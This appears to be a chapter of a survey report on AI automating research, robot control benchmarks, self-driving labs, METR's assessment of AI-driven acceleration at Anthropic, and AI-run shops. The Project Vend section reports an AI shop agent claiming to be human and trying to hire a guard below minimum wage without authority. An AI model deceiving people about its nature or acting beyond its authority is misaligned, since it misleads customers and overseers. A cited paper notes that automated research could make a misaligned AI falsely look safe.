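The experiments in these tests used very little computing power. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, TasteVal's 40 hours come to about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, about one 70,000th of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. An agent can make hundreds of half-hour attempts on a small model, but no company could train hundreds of full-size models to see which method works best. TasteVal therefore can't show whether discoveries made on small models hold for large ones.

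Slow feedback could also affect safety. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing each possible fix would take much longer. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

Researchers also often have to devise their own ways to measure progress. For four of the TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring code and the data for checking results. Opus 5.0 nearly always built its own tests, but its compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The human experts also had the score available and might have done worse without it too.

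For some goals, nobody knows how to write a good test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if the research agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid this danger, because a bad fix that would have fooled a person can still fail a benchmark. But some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to have written one, so the agents would have no score to improve.

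## Tests of AI controlling robots and laboratory equipment

AI is still much worse at handling objects than at operating software. In November 2026, the best language model succeeded in 41% of its attempts at 16 tasks with real two-armed robots. In a simulation that month, no model managed to leave even one item of laundry in a washing machine. Progress is fast, though. Two months earlier, the best success rate on the real-robot tasks was 20%. AI can already direct thousands of experiments in some laboratories, where machines move identical containers between fixed positions.

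### Why movement is harder to automate than reasoning

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. In *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs*, Ma states this paradox in terms of computing: high-level reasoning needs little of it, and basic sensory and motor skills need a lot. That version has held up poorly, since models that prove theorems use enormous amounts of computing. Moravec himself attributed the paradox to evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while people have done mathematics for only a few thousand, so walking feels easy to us even though it requires complicated calculations.

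The paradox describes a pattern and isn't a law. Recognising objects in photographs was once a standard example of something computers couldn't do.

Scarce data is a more practical obstacle. Language models learn from trillions of tokens of existing text, but hardly anyone records the joint angles of an arm as it changes a pump seal. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained its first general model, π0 (2024), on about 10,000 hours of robot data. At 50 movements a second, that is 1.8 billion sets of joint positions, and consecutive sets are nearly identical. Much of such data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task. One full-time operator would need about five years to record 10,000 hours.

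Small position errors matter more when a robot is touching something. A robot hand can be half a millimetre out of place in empty air and do no harm. If it is pressing a seal against a steel shaft, and the arm and parts together have a stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre, the same error produces a force of 50 newtons. That is about the weight of a five-kilogram bag of rice, and it might chip the seal. Friction can also hold a part still until the push is strong enough to move it, and then the part jumps. Cameras can't measure these forces directly, and the robot's hand often hides the point of contact.

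Google DeepMind's results for Gemini Robotics 2, a model from July 2026, fit this explanation. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the robot succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in, which requires lining up the threads.

Robots also have to react quickly. A glass that slips out of a gripper at table height hits the floor in less than half a second. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that a robot needs more than accurate spatial reasoning, because its decisions have to keep pace with the physical world. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, attributes the long delays between a language model's commands to slow thinking and limited internet speeds.

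Physical mistakes are also harder to undo. An agent that breaks a program can usually restore a saved copy, but if a robot cracks a seal, someone has to replace it, and a robot that hits a mechanic may do permanent harm. This makes learning slower as well as riskier. Trial and error works well for code because a computer can start again in seconds, but if a robot spills coolant, someone has to clean it up before the next attempt.

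### How a vision-language-action model works

In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 popularised vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers took a model trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on records of robots at work. They divided the range of each kind of movement, such as how far the hand goes left or right, into 256 steps. If the range is 20 centimetres, each step is about 0.8 millimetres. The model could then write a movement as a short string of numbers, much as it writes words.

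Over about 6,000 trials, the researchers compared RT-2 with other models, including its predecessor, RT-1. With unfamiliar objects and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%. RT-2 had learned about extinct animals from the web, so it could pick out a toy dinosaur when someone asked for the extinct animal. It had not learned any new movements from the web, however, and could only apply the movements in its robot data to new objects.

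Writing out numbers one at a time is slow. π0 produces a whole second of movement at once:

1. Cameras photograph the scene, and software turns the pictures, the instruction and the current joint angles into a form the network can process.
2. A vision-language model with about 3 billion weights works out what is in the scene and how it relates to the instruction.
3. A smaller network starts with a block of random numbers, which stand for the robot's movements at each of the next 50 moments. It corrects the whole block ten times until the numbers describe a smooth movement.
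4. The robot carries out the first half second of the movement. The cameras then take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

Each correction in the third step follows the formula

a ← a + 0.1 × v(a, o)

Here, a is the block of movements, o is what the robot observes (including the instruction), and v is the direction of the correction. Developers train the network by mixing random noise into movements from real demonstrations and adjusting the weights until v points back towards the demonstrator's movements.

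The random start is useful because a task can have several good solutions. If half the demonstrators reach around the left side of a pipe and half around the right, a network that learned the average movement would hit the pipe, but one that starts from random numbers can go around either side.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

A robot can't complete an hour's work by planning only one second of movement at a time. Google DeepMind (2025) therefore uses a reasoning model to plan and a vision-language-action model to move the robot. In its example of sorting rubbish into the correct bins for the robot's location, the robot has to look up the local rules online, work out which bin each object belongs in, and then put everything away.

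*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner that works with an action model. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, watches the room, decides on the next step, passes it to the action model and tracks progress until the job is done. It can retry failed steps and manage jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. A smaller action model runs on the robot itself, without an internet connection, and typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot.

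For a robot that fits a pump seal, the division of labour might look like this:

| Part of the system | What it decides | Time between decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Drain the housing before removing the old seal | Seconds |
| Vision-language-action model | How the arm and fingers move over the next second | About half a second |
| Motor controller | How much current each motor gets | About a millisecond |

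Other companies use similar designs. In 2025 Figure, which makes humanoid robots, described Helix, a system in which a large model runs 7 to 9 times a second and a small one 200 times a second. In such designs, the planner can command a movement the controller can't make, or fail to detect that a step went wrong. If the old seal is still half on the shaft and the planner has recorded it as removed, every later step will fail.

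### Unfamiliar homes

Many robot demonstrations take place in rooms where the robot has trained. In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested π0.5, a successor to its π0 model, in three homes that were not in its training data. A wheeled robot running the model tidied kitchens and bedrooms, doing jobs such as putting dishes in a sink. The model's training data included about 400 hours of housework by wheeled robots in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. In a related experiment, a version with this training did about as well in a new setting as one that had trained there.

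Varied experience can evidently make up for unfamiliarity with a particular room. But the jobs were fairly simple, and finishing some of the steps earned partial credit.

The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a harder test, a set of "Olympic" events for household robots. He expected robots to need a sense of force for tasks such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he "wildly underestimated" what a robot can do with only cameras and simple grippers. The company Physical Intelligence tried the events using robots without force sensors. A person guided the robots through each task by remote control hundreds of times, and a model learned from the recordings. The company reported an average success rate of 52% across the events it tried.

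This weakens the argument that robots need special sensors to handle contact, at least when they have plenty of demonstrations to learn from. A factory that changes a pump seal twice a year would take more than a century to record a few hundred demonstrations, so it would depend on ones recorded elsewhere, probably on different pumps.

Longer household jobs were much harder. Stanford University's 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge included 50 of them in a simulated home and provided teams with 10,000 teleoperated demonstrations, totalling about 1,200 hours. The organisers tested each leading system on ten new versions of every task. The winning team, which had adapted π0.5, scored 26%, including partial credit. The robots had to find things, carry them between rooms and remember what they had already done, so they had many more chances to fail than in a short test at a table.

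### Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026, and tested it on more than 200 tasks. It is an action model, and it works with the same kind of separate planner as its predecessor. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), lists success rates for the new model and an earlier baseline:

| Task | Baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
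| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

Google DeepMind chose these examples. Across whole categories of tasks, success rates rose by 30% to 100% in relative terms, where an increase from 40% to 52% would be a 30% gain. The baseline, which scored zero with the dustpan, may also make the improvement look larger than it was. Gemini Robotics 2 had scored 32% on a dustpan task in July, so the tests or the models must have differed.

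Soft objects remain difficult for robots. A toolbox lid moves in only one way, but trousers can lie in countless shapes, and each fold changes the shape the robot has to handle next.

The new model can also adjust its movements during a task to avoid hazards. 智东西 reports that this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. These percentages don't measure how often the robot still hit someone.

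### Language models at the controls

In September 2026, an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026) described the fifth version as astonishingly good in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Astra is a general model for text, images and computer use, so the painting raised the possibility that robots might not need specialised models.

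Ember-0 tests how well AI models control real two-armed robots. The robotics company XDOF has each model attempt 16 tasks, with 30 tries per task, and people label the missed grasps and collisions. The tasks include tilting a tray to roll a ball into a bowl and pulling a towel to bring a toy within reach. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had done before on this test, and all 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt had failed.

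Luck can't explain a gain of that size over 480 trials. Still, a robot that fails more than half the time is no use for most work unless someone is there to supervise it.

Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. Google DeepMind uses the same division between planner and controller.

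General models are strongest at planning. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes RoboColiseum, a simulated contest in October that compared four general models with specialised robot models. The general models were far better at following instructions and at spatial understanding. All four lost to a specialised model called Paimon at more complicated handling, such as opening doors and pouring. In one case, a general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles.

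The contest's organisers also removed parts of GPT-6 Astra's harness to see which ones mattered. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, Astra's success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 minutes to 58.3. Without a record of its earlier actions, it put a block into a box in only two of four layouts, down from all four. In both failures, it picked up the block but then repeated the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. These samples are small, but times this long rule out many uses.

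Since then, general models have kept improving. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into an index and finds that language models hold the top two places. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. In the year before that, the share rose only from 17% to 25%.

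Playground's headline figure puts the top system's odds of beating π0, a model from 2024, at 104 to one, so the top system would win about 99% of comparisons between the two. It could still fail at most of the tasks, because the odds measure only how it performs relative to π0.

### A simulated humanoid with ten jobs

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models ran in harnesses for coding agents, so they could write and run programs to move the robot. The ten tasks imitate housework and light industrial work:

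| Task | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|
| Toy piano | Play a given melody |
| Chess | Play Black's checkmate in one move, then let go of the piece |
| Abacus | Add a given number to the one on the abacus |
| Box to shelf | Carry a box from a table to the right shelf |
| Dishwasher | Put a dish in the rack |
| Laundry | Put every piece from a chair into the drum of a washing machine |
| Conveyor | Fit a part fully onto a cart that a conveyor brings |
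| Pour-over coffee | Pour at least 150 ml through a dripper and spill at most 5% |
| Plants | Give every pot at least 60 ml and spill at most 20% |
| Walking | Reach a goal without moving a package |

Each model first practiced each task for five episodes, each in a different scene, and kept only the notes and programs it wrote. In the scored episodes, it attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each time with a fresh copy of those files. Its weights never changed, so it could benefit from practice only through what it had written.

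GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, they scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100. Astra therefore averaged about 26 points in the 39 episodes it failed, which suggests that it often completed part of the task.

Results varied widely by task. Every model reached the goal in every walking episode, and Astra also succeeded in every piano, abacus and conveyor episode. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. The other six tasks produced 21 successes in 60 episodes, none of them in laundry. In 90 episodes, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack.

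The piano and abacus tasks depend heavily on working out the answer, after which the robot only has to press keys or slide beads whose positions don't change much. Laundry needs no calculation, but the clothes bend, tangle and slip. The results roughly match what Moravec's paradox would predict. The conveyor task is an exception, because Astra fitted the part onto the cart every time even though this involves contact and precise alignment.

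Ten episodes per task is a small sample. If Astra's true success rate at the conveyor were only 75%, it would still succeed in all ten episodes about one time in 18. Its overall lead over Fable 5.2 is more reliable because each model ran 100 episodes, but another set of ten tasks might have produced a different gap.

### Simulation and real machines

Simulation removes several obstacles to training robots. A thousand simulated robots running at normal speed produce 24,000 hours of experience a day, more than twice the robot data used to train π0. Their mistakes damage no real objects, and the program resets the scene for the next attempt.

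A simulator only approximates the real world. A developer has to choose a value for the friction between a seal and a shaft, but the real value changes when there is oil on the shaft. Real motors respond late, gears have some play, and cameras get dirty. In RoboColiseum, all four language models did worse when the organisers added noise to the images or blocked part of the lens.

Developers often deal with this by randomly varying the simulation's settings. If a robot practises with friction anywhere from very low to very high, the real value will probably fall within the range it has learned to handle. This works well for walking, because the feet are fairly rigid and the ground usually is too, but less well for cloth and liquids, whose behaviour the simulator may get wrong at every setting.

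AI can also build the simulations. According to 智东西, Google DeepMind used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to turn pictures of real scenes into thousands of simulated exercises for Gemini Robotics 2.5, and combined these with real demonstrations. Argon also watched videos of failed attempts, suggested causes and tested possible fixes.

A low score in simulation doesn't always mean that a real robot would fail. GPT-6.2 Astra unfolded a real T-shirt on Ember-0 but got no laundry into the simulated machine. Badly simulated cloth could make a task harder than it is in reality, but the tasks and robots were different, so it's unclear how much the simulator affected the results. To measure its effect, researchers would have to run the same tasks on the same robot in both settings.

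### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, an AI chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the AI uses the results to choose the next ones. The machines need little dexterity and avoid most of the problems that a robot has with laundry, because they move standard plates, each with hundreds of small wells, between instruments in fixed positions.

In a study published in February 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, software checked that the laboratory could make them, and the results went back to the model. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The best one made the protein for about 40% less than the previous best published method.

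The study improved a practical process, but it covered only one protein and one production system. People still loaded supplies and improved the procedures. The problem also suited automation unusually well, because each experiment was small and cheap and gave a number that the model could try to improve.

Interpreting results can be harder than running experiments. In 2023, researchers reported that A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the data and argued that the laboratory had misidentified many of its products and discovered no new materials. The robots had mixed and heated the powders successfully, so a test of the machinery alone would not have caught the problem.

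AI can also contribute designs while a conventional laboratory does the physical work. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design new proteins using reasoning and code, a job that usually requires specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding for each of five targets. Specialised models still helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

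A robot with an 11% success rate would be useless for repairing pumps, but the same rate can be very useful in protein design because a laboratory can test many candidates and keep the best. If each design independently has an 11% chance of binding, the chance that at least one of 20 binds is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. To become a medicine, a protein that binds must also be safe and work in the body, and those tests take years however quickly a model can produce new designs.

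## Measurements of AI-driven progress inside AI companies

Benchmarks measure how well AI does research on set problems, not whether it already helps companies produce better models sooner. Most of the evidence about that is in the companies' private records. In a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's records, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public version of the assessment.

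### Four measures of speed

People often confuse four ways of measuring what AI does for an AI company:

- Share of code: how much of the new code AI writes.
- Output per engineer: how much work one person finishes in a given time.
- Speed of research: how quickly the company finds ways to make better models.
- Speed of capability growth: how quickly the models themselves improve.

The share of code written with AI can be much larger than the gain in engineering speed. In April 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that well over 30% of the company's new code involved AI suggestions that engineers had accepted. In June he estimated that AI had increased the company's engineering speed by about 10%. Engineers still had to decide what to build, and to review and test the code.

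AI also changes which work people do. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that this makes the share of work done by AI nearly useless as a measure. If an engineer asks an agent for ten charts when two would have been enough, the share of code written by AI and the engineer's output both go up, but the research may be no better.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, explains why a large speedup in one part of a job can have a small effect on the whole. Suppose a researcher needs five days to program an experiment and five days to run it. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the experiment takes 5.5 days instead of 10, so the whole is about 1.8 times faster. The same law limited the pump-seal project, where faster thinking couldn't shorten the wear test. For different shares of the work, it gives:

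| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if that share is 10 times faster | Overall speedup if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, applies similar reasoning to the amount of code Anthropic produces. If programming used to take half of engineers' time, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before, faster programming can at most double the amount of code. A bigger increase would mean the other work had also become faster, or that engineers now write code they would once have skipped.

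The law describes one project at a time. If the company has spare chips, a researcher who starts a second experiment while the first is running can finish more than 1.8 times as many experiments.

### How METR measured Anthropic's progress

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. The team saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models.

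The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so an AECI score can't be compared directly with a public score such as Claude Fable 5.2's 174.

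An analyst can detect an acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. METR's main estimate of this ratio is 1.9, which would mean that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

METR could include unreleased models in this calculation because it learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The newer internal models make a lasting change in pace more plausible.

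| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumed difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and that METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later growth look more impressive.

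METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

### Why METR credits AI

METR confidently ruled out another possible explanation for the acceleration, faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on it.

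The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

New training methods are another possible explanation. In a study of public models, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to the arrival of models that reason before they answer. People could invent another method like that with little help from AI, and the graph would look much the same.

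In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the survey was small and people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

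Still, a 12-fold gain for staff and a doubling of capability growth are compatible. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, connects them in three steps in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

1. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms. If each contributed half of past growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
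2. Research needs both labour and computing for experiments. If they matter equally and the computing doesn't speed up, labour must increase by the square of the desired gain, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, keeping up the pace might take about ten times the labour.

The result is close to the staff's own figure, but it depends heavily on the second step. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour would have to increase about 4-fold if it has two thirds of the weight, 6-fold if it has half, and 16-fold if it has one third. A poll based on emoji reactions isn't enough to determine which weight is right.

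### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but not what Anthropic had removed.

The missing parts concern some of the most important questions. Readers can check the public account of AECI but not METR's main reasons for crediting AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. Outsiders might therefore be unable to tell if a shortage of chips for experiments were about to slow Anthropic down.

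Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, because rivals could use a list of what works at one company. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Interests and the missing comparison

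Anthropic filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, three days before METR finished its work at the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research could therefore help persuade investors.

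Anthropic also has reasons to report a low number, since rapid acceleration makes regulation more likely and triggers duties under its own safety policy, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the figures in the private version, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's concession about Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

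Even complete and honest records would lack a comparison group, because nobody can observe the same company over the same year without AI. Hiring, new methods and better AI all arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Other developers make a poor comparison because they use AI too. A company could learn more by giving randomly chosen teams an older model for a few months, but those teams would work more slowly.

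Company data have a big advantage over tests such as TasteVal because they cover full-size models and the real work of building them. The data would be more useful if companies all reported the same measures. For example, the OpenAI and Google figures on employees' requests and Google DeepMind's savings from AlphaEvolve are not directly comparable with METR's growth rate.

In September, Anthropic published methods for measuring three things that other companies could also track: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing. Anthropic said in its announcement that the division of computing is among the easiest to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

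### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for automated research that can be reached in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, defined as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

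Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had published an assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

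METR's estimate of a doubling can be consistent with the words about observation, because the policy compares the current pace both with the fastest earlier progress and with what Anthropic would expect now without much help from AI. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times its old rate, so AI has sped it up only about 1.7 times. Cotra thinks the same evidence means Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it with the models of July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not.

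Basing a safety rule on expectations makes sense because benchmark scores are available only after the research that produced them. Anthropic admitted on November 2 that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's forecasts for future models are among the redacted evidence, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

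Other companies set their thresholds differently. In OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the highest threshold for self-improvement is AI that can fully automate AI research. One sign would be developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Doubling the pace of development would fall well short of this. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes a level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress relative to historical rates.

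If Anthropic crosses its threshold, its policy calls for more detailed records of AI development, AI monitoring for suspicious behaviour by people or models, stronger security and further alignment tests. The policy doesn't require the company to stop.

### The 14-day wait

On November 30, Anthropic CEO Amodei proposed laws that would include a speed limit on AI improving AI (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei describes the delay as an experiment, and it could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). He proposes that the law require a delay of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

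The wait applies only to the newest model, so researchers can presumably keep using the previous one. If a new model arrives every 70 days and makes research 20% faster than the last, using the old model for the first 14 days would reduce Anthropic's progress in that cycle by only about 3%.

A wait would matter much more if AI could produce its own successor within days. If each generation depended on research by the one before, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait four. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He imagines six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off, with waits totalling just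 84 days.

Anthropic could also use the wait to make a small part of the missing comparison, by recording how many experiments its researchers finish in the two weeks before they get a new model and in the two weeks after. That would be too short to reveal an effect on the next model's capabilities, but it might show whether people who feel 12 times faster also get more research done.

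## AI agents and robots in commercial use

Outside AI companies, AI already does a lot of paid work, nearly always with people checking the results or stepping in when something goes wrong. Shops that AI agents manage have mostly lost money. Programmers write far more code with AI but release only somewhat more software. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers every day, but most humanoid robots in industry are still being tested.

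### Shops and companies run by AI

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to stock popular products, make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

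For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, an AI safety company, switched to newer models and better tools. Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic thinks these procedures helped much more than the second agent it appointed as chief executive. That agent ran on the same model and had the same weaknesses. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them.

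Claudius was still too eager to please. It was ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. It also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. People approved the purchases, delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of bad deals. The shop's customers were mostly Anthropic staff, so it never had to attract the public.

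Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit, according to Stan (2026), *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. By September 2026 the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of the AI's tokens, according to press reports in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One clerk felt he was almost running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. But he called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when people needed time off.

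Luna also lost track of an attendance policy it had written months earlier. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Andon Labs had to tell Luna to search its notes. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, told reporters that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

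Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm with poor results. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity, the internet connection and a permit for outdoor seating. In about its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) adds that it bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. Andon Labs says Mona forgets old orders because they drop out of its context window, which could explain the gloves but is unlikely to explain the eggs.

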